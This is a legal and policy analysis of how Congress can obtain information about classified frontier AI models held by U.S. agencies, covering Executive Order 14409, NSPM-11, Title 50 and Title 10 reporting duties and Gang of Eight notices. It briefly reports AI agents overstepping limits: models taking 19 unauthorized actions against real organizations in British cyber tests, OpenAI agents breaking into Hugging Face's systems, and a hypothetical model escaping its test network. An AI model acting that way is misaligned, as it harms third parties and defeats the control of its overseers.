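# How Congress can learn what classified frontier AI models can do

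## Government-held frontier models and the rules of secrecy

U.S. intelligence and defense agencies test and use frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability developers have reached. Some of these models are sold to the public, and others have not yet been released. A model is government-held if an agency can run or test it, either by keeping its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the agency's own computers or by sending queries to a service the developer runs. Congress funds this work and writes the laws that govern it, but much of what the agencies learn is secret.

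Suppose that testers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, find that an unreleased model can break into a type of control system that power companies use. A legislator might learn of this from the NSA, which might brief a committee because a law requires it or because the agency chooses to. The developer might brief the committee instead. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the staff of a House committee separate classified briefings on their newest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Or a foreign tester might publish similar findings. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that two American models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity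 tests, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

But neither the companies nor the British have to tell Congress anything, and the White House can pressure both. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review, according to a Politico story that Reuters relayed in the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The dependable source for Congress would be the executive branch itself.

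### What the executive holds

The largest public commitment dates from May 1, 2026. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), lists eight suppliers of AI for the department's classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The networks are labeled Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) described as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

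The announcement says little about what happens on the classified networks. It gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and, as evidence of progress, says that more than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it. But GenAI.mil is unclassified, so these figures don't cover the classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the Secretary of Defense on July 6 that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the department had provided no details of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use." She asked for the full contract language by July 20. Her letter is one senator's account, and the department may have told another committee more in private.

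Agencies also see models before the public does. The Commerce Department's small testing body made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). By then the center had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply it with versions whose safeguards they have reduced. These versions will attempt things that the public version declines, so the testers may have seen abilities that no customer has.

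For a while the Commerce center was the most open part of the system. But by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

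The NSA has been expanding its role. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies involved or the models the NSA uses, or say whether any developer had given it an unreleased system. In October, President Trump appointed the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, whose oversight extends to the NSA, to lead a new AI task force, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

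VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The claim is hard to check because he cited no named source and identified none of the models. If he is right, officials have been deciding which AI products reach the market without any public record. His article also suggests that such secrets are kept well, because the administration and the developers had been discussing AI and encryption since the summer without outsiders knowing.

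### Executive Order 14409

The NSA's formal role comes from an order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government and private networks. Section 3 covers model testing and gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian cyber-defense agency) 60 days, until August 1, to set up the arrangements.

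Section 3(a) requires these agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define a covered frontier model. An outsider who has neither the tests nor the threshold cannot determine whether a given model qualifies.

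The label also depends only on cyber capability. Giving expert help with a biological weapon or deceiving its testers would not make a model "covered", so a legislator who asked only about covered frontier models could miss a model that did either.

Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Thirty days of government access is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms. The access period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, possibly well before the public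 can use it. News reports often omit both points by describing the provision as a 30-day review before release.

Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect the developer, which is giving outsiders access to its most valuable property. The order does not settle whether an agency bound by such conditions may share what it learns with a congressional committee, so a careful committee would ask to read the conditions.

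Section 3(c) bars reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, which seems at odds with VandeHei's report that models were rejected. The companies may have given way to requests, or officials may have used other powers, as they had in June, when the government required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models. That directive came ten days after the order and three days after the model's launch, and rested on concerns about "emerging and foundational technologies" and a disputed security flaw, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from RUSI, a British defense think tank. Anyone trying to learn what the government has done to a model therefore has to ask about export controls as well as Order 14409.

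The order does not require anyone to report to Congress. Agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and under section 2, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, could get access to covered models. Neither list includes Congress or its committees. The omission does not bar anyone from briefing Congress, and because the order applies "consistent with applicable law", any duty that a statute already imposes remains in force.

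Even a full report on the program would give Congress incomplete information. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework is written, but few people have read it. A White House official told Axios that it was complete by the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4 officials went through it with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to companies in the process (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10,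 according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The public knows about the framework only through hearsay, though the accounts agree on a good deal. According to people who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* on the framework's contents (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Various administration officials carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

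One reported provision shows how weak this kind of evidence is. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a serious restriction, since companies use unreleased models internally. It could also mean government employees, which would be routine. The document's exact wording would presumably settle the question. But according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026), the White House did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so even the companies are working largely from memory. The same sources told Axios that the final text had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. OpenAI's agents had recently caused such an incident when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during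 tests of an unreleased model.

The order classifies the benchmark, so a legislator's request to see it has to go through clearances and secure rooms. None of these reports describes the framework as classified. The White House has simply declined to release it, and could send it to a committee at any time.

The case for secrecy is also much stronger for the benchmark than for the rest of the review. If the benchmark's tasks became public, developers could train their models on them, which would make the scores much less meaningful. A foreign intelligence service could also learn which attacks the NSA thinks an AI can carry out. It is harder to see what an adversary would gain from knowing which officials conduct the review or what counts as state of the art. Critics on both sides of the debate over AI regulation have objected to the closed process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute,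 a think tank that favors light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime", while Representative Lori Trahan, who wants more federal oversight of frontier AI, told reporters that such governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

### Memorandum 11 and the end of NSM-25

Order 14409 covers the testing of models that companies build. Three days after that order, on June 5, Trump signed a directive on how agencies use AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main instruction is to adopt AI quickly. Agencies must give national security staff the leading frontier models "without delay", buy from several suppliers, and make sure that no company can switch off or alter a system the military depends on. They may customize commercial models or develop their own. Their use of AI must respect the Constitution and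 privacy law, and commanders and agency heads are accountable for that.

Several provisions of Memorandum 11 require reports or similar disclosures, but the named recipients all work in the executive branch, and none of the provisions gives Congress a role. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, but must then notify the White House advisers for national security and for science and technology in writing within 30 days. Standard methods for testing AI go to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review before any publication. Section 3(c) calls for a new policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements", but does not say who will receive the reports. That policy was due on September 3, 2026, along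 with a classified annex to the memorandum.

The memorandum also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, identified others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing their risks. The new memorandum has no equivalent, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. The Biden framework also required agencies to compile a yearly use-case inventory listing their high-impact uses of AI.

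The White House justified the change in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) by saying that NSM-25 was outdated, burdened adoption with "ideological mandates", and left the military dependent on single vendors. None of these complaints is an argument against keeping an inventory, but the inventory lost its basis along with the rest of the guidance. It could come back, because the new governance policy should be consistent "to the extent appropriate" with the rules for civilian agencies, which include inventories. A committee can still ask for any inventories that agencies compiled before the instruction was rescinded.

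### Four things to find out

The question "What is the government doing with frontier AI?" is too vague to put to an agency. A legislator might want to know which models the agency has, what they can do, what the agency uses them for, and who may use them. The legislator could get a complete answer to one of these questions and no answer to the others.

The NSA can have "access" to a model without possessing it. Defense One explained that access can mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing. An agency that relies on a model someone else controls can lose it, as parts of the NSA temporarily lost Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. A product name may not identify the model, because agencies may customize what they buy. Reflection, one of the eight companies in the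 May agreements, had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote her letter, so outsiders had nothing to examine.

The classified benchmark measures models' capability, at least for cyber operations, but shows little about how agencies use them. A model that finds software flaws can help an agency repair American networks or break into foreign ones, and the NSA is reportedly trying out a version of Mythos for both purposes. These uses differ greatly in law and in risk, although the same test score applies to both. Most of Warren's questions were about use: whether AI helps select targets, how the department checks the accuracy of AI output, and whether anyone runs AI over bulk data about Americans. She also asked how the department compares models from different providers for a given task. That question is about capability, and the department could answer it fully without discussing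 targets.

The last of the four, who may use a model, extends beyond the government. Officials help pick the trusted partners who receive covered models early, and Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could be one. The choice determines which companies can repair their systems first, and perhaps which get a commercial head start. RUSI's analysis describes a "quiet relocation" of such questions out of open politics, which seems true of Order 14409. Selecting partners distributes a valuable good, and legislatures usually expect to hear about decisions of that kind, but Congress has no assured way to read the framework under which this one is made.

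### Levels, compartments and need to know

Secrecy rules can split up the answers further. The US government classifies information at three levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: confidential for damage to national security, secret for serious damage and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. A security clearance is a finding that a person is fit to see information up to a given level. To see any particular information, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires it.

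A clearance alone does not give access to some classified information. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that only people approved for a particular compartment may see. A special access program, common in the military, is a classified program with tighter controls than its classification level normally requires. Admitting someone to a compartment or program is called a read-in. For a small number of waived programs, officials brief a few committee leaders orally instead of sending Congress the normal reports.

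Different facts about the same model could fall under different secrecy rules. The existence of an agency's contract for it could be public, its score on the NSA's benchmark could be secret, and the operation in which analysts used it to get into a foreign network could be in a compartment that forty people can access. An official who briefs Congress on the score may not know about the operation, and may not be allowed to mention that the compartment exists.

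Congress has adapted to this system by concentrating intelligence oversight in two committees. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976 and 1977 after investigations of abuses by the intelligence agencies, oversee the NSA and the rest of the intelligence community. Together they include a few dozen of Congress's 535 members. Frontier AI falls only partly within their jurisdiction. The agreements of May 2026 are military contracts, which the armed services committees oversee, and still other committees oversee the Commerce Department's testing center.

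Members of Congress are eligible for classified information by virtue of their office, so they need no security clearance or the background investigation that their staff must undergo. They must still have a need to know, which Executive Order 13526 of 2009, the order that governs classification, defines as "a determination within the executive branch". The agencies also hold the documents, set their classification and control who is read in, so in practice the executive branch decides what a member sees.

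A serious argument for leaving it that way is that a software flaw found by a model is useful to an attacker until someone repairs it, and each additional person who knows about it adds to the risk of a leak. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the developers' work on encryption. But the officials who judge whether a legislator needs to know about a program often run it themselves, so they have an obvious stake in the decision.

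## Which law obliges the executive to report

Several statutes require the executive to tell Congress about secret work, so agencies cannot freely decide which legislators need to know. Each statute covers one category of activity and has its own recipients and deadlines. Depending on the category, Congress might hear about an agency's use of an AI model before it starts, two days after it ends, or never. A legislator therefore first has to determine which category the activity falls into.

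Most of these duties are in two parts of the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes: Title 50, which covers intelligence, and Title 10, which covers the armed forces. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that Title 50 emphasizes notifying the intelligence committees in advance. Under Title 10, the Defense Department generally tells the armed services committees about secret operations after they have begun, often in a briefing on the larger campaign they support. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and can work under either title, so the title that applies affects which committees are told and when.

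Congress wrote these laws largely in response to operations that presidents had kept from it. When President Eisenhower authorized the CIA to overthrow Iran's government in 1953, no statute required him to tell Congress. The first such requirement came in 1974. Congress tightened the rules after President Carter gave it no advance notice of the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, and again after the Reagan administration secretly funded Nicaragua's Contra rebels with money from arms sales to Iran. Each secret was something the government had done, and the resulting laws mostly cover government actions. They are less suited to an AI model, whose test results may matter before anyone has used it.

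### The general duty to inform

The broadest duty is in 50 U.S.C. 3091, *General congressional oversight provisions*. The President must ensure that the intelligence committees stay "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". The committees should therefore hear about some activities before they start, but this section gives them no power to approve or block those activities. They must also hear promptly about any illegal intelligence activity and what the government is doing to correct it.

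A companion section, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* (50 U.S.C. 3092), puts a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved in intelligence activities. They must volunteer information about all such activities, including work others do on the agency's behalf, and about significant failures. They must also give either committee any material on intelligence activities it requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity.

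The duty to answer requests may be more useful to a committee than the duty to volunteer information. The law does not list what "fully" covers or set a number of days for "currently", so an agency can volunteer very little and still claim to have complied. That claim is harder to make after a committee has asked in writing for a particular test report.

Neither section defines "significant". A report on a significant anticipated activity must be in writing, give the relevant facts and explain why the activity matters. But the executive sets the test for how much it must disclose, because the Director of National Intelligence sets the standards for these reports. DeVine pointed readers to the Director's Intelligence Community Directive 112, of June 2017, for what agencies have to report.

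The law on covert action contains the closest thing to a statutory test of significance. To decide whether a new step in an approved covert action is significant, the President must consider six factors. They include a significant risk of loss of life, the spending of significant funds, and a need for wider authority, including authority for research and development. The factors don't apply to other intelligence work, but a committee could cite them as evidence of what Congress means by "significant". An agency that spent heavily on computing for a frontier model and needed new authority to use it would meet two of the factors.

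### The due regard clause

Section 3092 requires agency heads to inform the committees only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting classified information about "sensitive intelligence sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters" from unauthorized disclosure. This limit applies both to what agencies must report unasked and to what committees request.

There are good reasons for such a clause. If a model has found a way into a foreign military's network, the access will last only until the target learns of it. A committee can judge whether the operation is wise and lawful without knowing which server the model entered, so an agency can probably leave that detail out of its briefing without weakening the committee's oversight.

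How much more an agency can leave out is disputed. Under section 3091(e), nothing in the National Security Act, which contains all these Title 50 duties, authorizes withholding information from the intelligence committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorized disclosure. Read with that provision, the due regard clause seems to let an agency take care over detail, format and timing, but not withhold a report entirely. An executive lawyer could answer that the phrase "to the extent consistent with" would be pointless if it never reduced what the committees received. The committees have the better argument when an agency tells them nothing, but a weaker case when it gives them a thin summary.

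The clause is also narrower than a general plea of secrecy, because it covers only some classified information. It doesn't mention the developer's trade secrets or promises of confidentiality that an agency makes to a company under Executive Order 14409. The tasks in the NSA's benchmark could well count as exceptionally sensitive, but it would be much harder to argue that the number of models the agency has tested or the dates of the tests do.

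### Covert action and the presidential finding

The strictest duty in Title 50 applies to covert action. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, 50 U.S.C. 3093, defines this as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends its role to stay hidden. The definition excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, as well as traditional counterintelligence, diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities.

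Covert action hides the sponsor of an act, while clandestine activity hides the act as well. Secretly copying a foreign minister's email is clandestine. Forging an email to force the minister from office is covert action, because the public sees the result but the United States hides its role.

The President must approve each covert action in a finding, a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the President can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding can't authorize something that has already happened, and it must name every agency that will take a significant part. The intelligence committees must receive the finding in writing before the action begins, although the President can limit it to the party and intelligence committee leaders (the Gang of Eight) or, in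 some cases, give notice late and explain why. Another section bars agencies from spending money on a covert action without a finding.

This duty is firm because it requires a particular document by a particular time. But the statute does not require the finding to describe the tools. The finding must disclose whether the government expects to use outside parties, but this requirement does not cover contractors. A finding could therefore authorize an influence campaign without mentioning that a contractor's AI model would write all the messages.

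The executive might also add a model to a covert action already under way. The President must notify the same legislators in writing of any significant change in the action, or any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. If a model replaced fifty people who wrote posts for a campaign, and began writing to millions of readers individually, a committee could fairly argue that the change required a new notice. Officials could reply that the audience and purpose were the same.

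### Special access programs and compartments

Other laws require reports on a program because it is unusually secret, whatever it does. In the Defense Department, these are called special access programs. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires an annual report on them to the defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers). The report must include a short description of each program in the budget, its main milestones, and its past and expected costs. Another annual report covers new programs and must give the reason for the special protection and list existing programs with similar technology or missions.

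Congress may no longer receive these reports. According to an editorial note in the Code, the requirement for both ended on December 31, 2021, under an earlier defense act, so a committee needs to check whether any later law restored it. The note does not mention a separate rule in the same section, which bars the department from starting a special access program until 30 days after it has notified the defense committees. The section also lets the Secretary waive some of the reporting, which is how waived programs originate.

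Intelligence agencies have an equivalent called controlled access programs. Under 50 U.S.C. 3091a, *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, an agency must notify Congress before it creates a program or a new compartment inside one, and can't spend national intelligence funds on it until it has done so. The Director of National Intelligence must brief Congress on every program at least twice a year. The notices and briefings go to the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the four party leaders.

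For frontier AI, the requirement to notify Congress before creating a compartment may be the most dependable Title 50 rule after the one on covert action, since nobody has to decide whether anything is significant. The NSA would have to notify Congress before creating a compartment for what it had learned about a model, but it would not owe a new notice if it put the results into an existing one. In that case, the next briefing should still describe the program's activity.

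### Cyber operations and cyber weapons

For military cyber operations, section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after any "sensitive military cyber operation". An operation qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- The armed forces carry it out, whether for attack or defense.
- It aims to affect the computers of a foreign terrorist organization or a country with which US forces are not in hostilities, or not in hostilities that the government has publicly acknowledged.
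- The department rates at least one of several risks as medium or high. The risks include collateral effects, political retaliation and unwanted detection.

The Secretary can also treat an operation as sensitive without any such rating. The rule does not cover cyberattacks in an openly acknowledged war or operations that officials rate as low-risk. The department makes the rating itself, which is a weakness when a new AI model is involved, because the people estimating the collateral effects may have little experience of how the model behaves outside tests.

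Section 396, on cyber weapons, comes closer to covering capability. Every quarter, the department must send the defense committees the combined results of its legal reviews of any "cyber capability that is intended for use as a weapon." It must also notify them within 48 hours after using an approved capability as a weapon. A general-purpose model that an agency bought to write code and summarize documents isn't obviously "intended" as a weapon, even if it is very good at breaking into networks, though attack software written by the model probably would be. Because the results are combined, the quarterly report might contain little about any one capability.

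Both sections exempt covert action, which the executive reports to the intelligence committees instead. Few military cyber operations will be covert action, though, because *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (10 U.S.C. 394) treats clandestine ones as traditional military activity, which needs no presidential finding. Operations not sensitive enough for a 48-hour notice should still come up in the briefings that *Quarterly cyber operations briefings* (10 U.S.C. 484) requires on all offensive and significant defensive operations.

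### Five cases

The table applies these laws to five hypothetical uses of a frontier model. A duty is firm if it has a clear trigger and a deadline, and weak if the agency can plausibly decide it does not apply.

| Case | Duty | Recipients | How firm | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA benchmarks an unreleased commercial model | General duty to inform (50 U.S.C. 3092), if the testing is an intelligence activity | Intelligence committees | Weak, but stronger once a committee requests the results | No fixed date; in advance if "significant" |
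| An agency uses a model to sift intercepts | General duty to inform (50 U.S.C. 3092) | Intelligence committees | Firm that a duty exists, weak on whether it covers the model | No fixed date; in advance if "significant" |
| A model runs a hidden influence campaign abroad | Presidential finding (50 U.S.C. 3093), or notice of a military plan (10 U.S.C. 398) | Intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight; defense committees for a military plan | Firm | Normally before it begins; within 48 hours after a military plan begins |
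| Cyber Command uses a model to attack a network | Notices of sensitive operations and cyber weapons (10 U.S.C. 395 and 396), quarterly briefing (10 U.S.C. 484) | Defense committees | Firm, though the department rates the risks | Within 48 hours afterward; otherwise quarterly |
| White House staff use a model for domestic political planning | None | None | None | None |

Section 3092 may not cover the NSA's benchmarking of models. The law applies to intelligence activities, not to everything an intelligence agency does, and because the NSA also defends networks, it could describe testing an American company's product as network protection. A committee could reply that the purpose of the tests is to learn what foreign adversaries might do with such a model, and that the NSA will surely consider the results when it plans its own spying. Results from the Commerce Department's testing center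 would be even harder to bring under this law, because the center is not an intelligence agency. Whether a finding about a model must be reported might therefore depend on who ran the test.

Sifting intercepts is plainly an intelligence activity, but the agency may have told the committees about the interception program years ago and may regard the model as just a better search tool. That view would be reasonable if the model only translated messages that analysts had already selected. If the model processed everything the agency collected and selected whom to investigate, that would be a new activity, and the agency should report it. If someone noticed that the model had searched Americans' communications in a way the law forbids, the duty to report illegal activity promptly would apply.

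In the influence case, which law applies depends on who runs the campaign. The CIA would need a finding, but a military command could run a similar campaign as a military information support operation, the Pentagon's term for efforts to influence foreign audiences. Section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires written notice to the defense committees within 48 hours after a new plan of this kind begins. The notice comes later than a finding would, but it must describe the intended audience, the tactics and techniques, and the expected cost, so it is more likely than a finding to reveal the use of a model.

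Federal law forbids covert actions intended to influence American politics, opinion or media, and clandestine military information operations designed to do so. Both bans depend on the operation's purpose, so they might not apply if a model posting in English for readers in Nigeria unintentionally reached many Americans.

Intention also matters in the Cyber Command case, because Section 395 applies to military operations intended to affect a foreign country or terrorist group. If a model under test escaped from its test network and broke into a foreign company's systems, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the law might not require 48-hour notice. Yet the defense committees would probably want to hear about such an accident more than about most planned operations.

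No reporting law covers the White House case as described. Domestic political planning isn't an intelligence activity. It also isn't covert action, which is meant to influence conditions abroad, so the ban on covert action aimed at American politics doesn't apply.

Two changes in the facts could change the answer. If an intelligence agency unlawfully supplied the staff with data or the model, the agency's role could be an illegal intelligence activity, which the President must report. And if the White House set the work up as a specially protected program, it might come under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, 50 U.S.C. 3348a, though a few aides using a chatbot would be unlikely to count as a program. That law covers sensitive programs "anywhere in the Federal Government", including those the President orders, and requires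 notice to the four party leaders 30 days before one starts.

### Whether possession of a model is enough

Almost all of these laws require a report only when someone acts or sets up a program, using triggers such as an "activity", an "operation", a "program" or a "use". An agency could test a model, learn that it can break into the control systems of power plants, and make no plan to act on the result. It might not have to tell Congress until it created a new compartment or a committee asked.

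Congress might not learn of the model from budgets either. Under the U.S. Code, agencies can generally spend appropriated money on intelligence only for activities that Congress has specifically authorized, or after notifying it of a change, so an expensive purchase should appear in an authorization or a notification. But developers submit models for testing under Order 14409 voluntarily, so there may be no purchase.

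The contrary reading is that a major new capability is itself significant. An agency seldom acquires a powerful tool without expecting to use it, so the acquisition is a sign of an "anticipated" activity. The definition in section 3091 also supports a broad reading, because it lists covert action and financial intelligence only as things that intelligence activities "includes", which leaves room for others. A broad reading also fits the law's purpose. If committees hear about a capability only after an agency has built operations around it, they have lost the chance to influence how the agency uses it, and it is hard to see how they were "fully and currently informed" before then.

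However, Congress has referred to capabilities expressly when it wanted to. The cyber weapons law requires quarterly reports on them, and the law on controlled access programs requires notice before an agency transfers "a capability" out of such a program. Section 3092 has no similar language. Section 705 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2026 authorization bill would also create a separate duty to report novel uses of AI before deployment, which suggests that the committee's members do not rely on the existing wording to produce such reports.

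The contrary reading is still better for a model that changes what an agency can do, such as by finding serious flaws faster than a whole team of experts. It is much weaker for an ordinary upgrade, and a rule that made every new version reportable would send the committees more notices than they could review. In practice, the agency applies the test first, so a committee can dispute the agency's judgment only if the committee already knows that the capability exists.

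### Section 609 of S. 4615

The same authorization bill could narrow the general duty. S. 4615, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out of the Senate Intelligence Committee in May 2026. Section 609 would change "includes" to "means" in the National Security Act's definition of "intelligence". The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that this would limit the term to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The section would also confine "national intelligence" to matters involving foreign threats.

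The result would be the same in three of the five cases. Sifting foreign intercepts is foreign intelligence by any definition, section 3091 expressly names covert action, and the military duties are in Title 10, which section 609 does not amend.

The amendment could change the benchmarking case, because the NSA could argue that a test of an American company's model is neither foreign intelligence nor counterintelligence, and so can't be an "intelligence activity". The best answer is that section 609 doesn't change the separate definition of "intelligence activities", which still uses the word "includes" and covers covert action. Covert action is an attempt to influence events, not to gather intelligence, so "intelligence activities" must be a broader term than "intelligence". This reading of the text seems right, but the amendment would still give a reluctant agency an argument that it doesn't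 have now.

The White House case would still fall outside the reporting laws, but the exception for unlawful help from an intelligence agency could become weaker. If an agency used a model to profile American voters for the President's staff, its lawyers could argue that the work had no foreign element and was therefore not an intelligence activity, so the duty to report illegal intelligence activities did not apply. The committee is unlikely to want that result, since other parts of its bill restrict domestic intelligence work. A sentence in section 609 saying that the section does not narrow the meaning of "intelligence activities" in section 3091 would prevent it.

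## Briefings limited to the Gang of Eight or a few committee leaders

A law that requires the executive to tell Congress about secret work may not require it to tell a whole committee. For covert action, the President can limit notice to eight of Congress's 535 members, known as the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee. Officials sometimes tell even fewer people about other secret programs, and those are the programs most likely to involve tests of an AI model.

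### How the President limits notice of a covert action

The procedure dates from 1980, after the Iran rescue mission that President Carter had kept from Congress. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013). Congress was already reducing the audience for reports on covert action. The 1980 law repealed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 and confined these reports to the two intelligence committees (Congressional Research Service, 2006). It also let the President notify only eight members of Congress in special cases.

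Under section 3093(c) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President may limit access to a finding only after determining that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The statute doesn't define those circumstances. In 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, the legislators who negotiated a revision of the law wrote that limited notice was for actions of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life". They also expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge among its own officials just as tightly. Both statements are in the report accompanying the revision, so they are a guide to what Congress meant, not a binding test.

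The President must still give the Gang of Eight the finding in writing before the covert action begins and explain in writing why others are left out. Each intelligence committee's chair gets a signed copy. Within 180 days, the President must either open the finding to all members of both committees or send the eight a new statement that the limits remain essential. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the law doesn't limit renewals, so a President could keep a finding from the full committees indefinitely.

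Under the statute, the renewed statement goes only to the eight, although the Congressional Research Service's 2013 account describes it as going to every committee member. The other members must receive notice that a restricted finding exists and a "general description" of it, consistent with the reasons for restricting it. On the Senate committee, which had 17 voting members in 2026, the other 15 might learn that the government was trying to weaken a hostile government's propaganda, but probably not that an AI model was writing and sending the messages. The notice would at least let a member ask the chair whether the finding involved AI.

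A President who tells nobody in Congress in advance must later inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a President who skips the Gang of Eight therefore seems to lose the option of limited notice afterward. DeVine reads the duty to inform the full committees as also applying after Gang of Eight notices, which would make the duty much stronger, but the statute applies it only when the President gave neither ordinary nor limited notice.

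Congress added the requirements for written reasons, a 180-day review and a general description in 2010. The House committee had wanted to go further and let each committee, rather than the President, decide how to limit notice. The Obama administration threatened a veto in July 2009, and the House accepted the Senate's milder changes.

### What the briefed leaders can do

The Gang of Eight can't veto a covert action. They can raise objections with the President, who might hesitate to go ahead if all eight were opposed. The CIA generally starts a covert action with money from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. The leaders could urge their committees not to refill it, but they would have to tell their colleagues why.

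The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight leaders to inform the full committees. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said that the eight would decide when to do this and that the committees would write procedures for it. The committees' rules still had no such procedures in 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) adds that arguably no statute restricts how the leaders share what they hear with other committee members. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* drew on an earlier edition of that research to suggest that the House's 2009 amendment might not have been needed.

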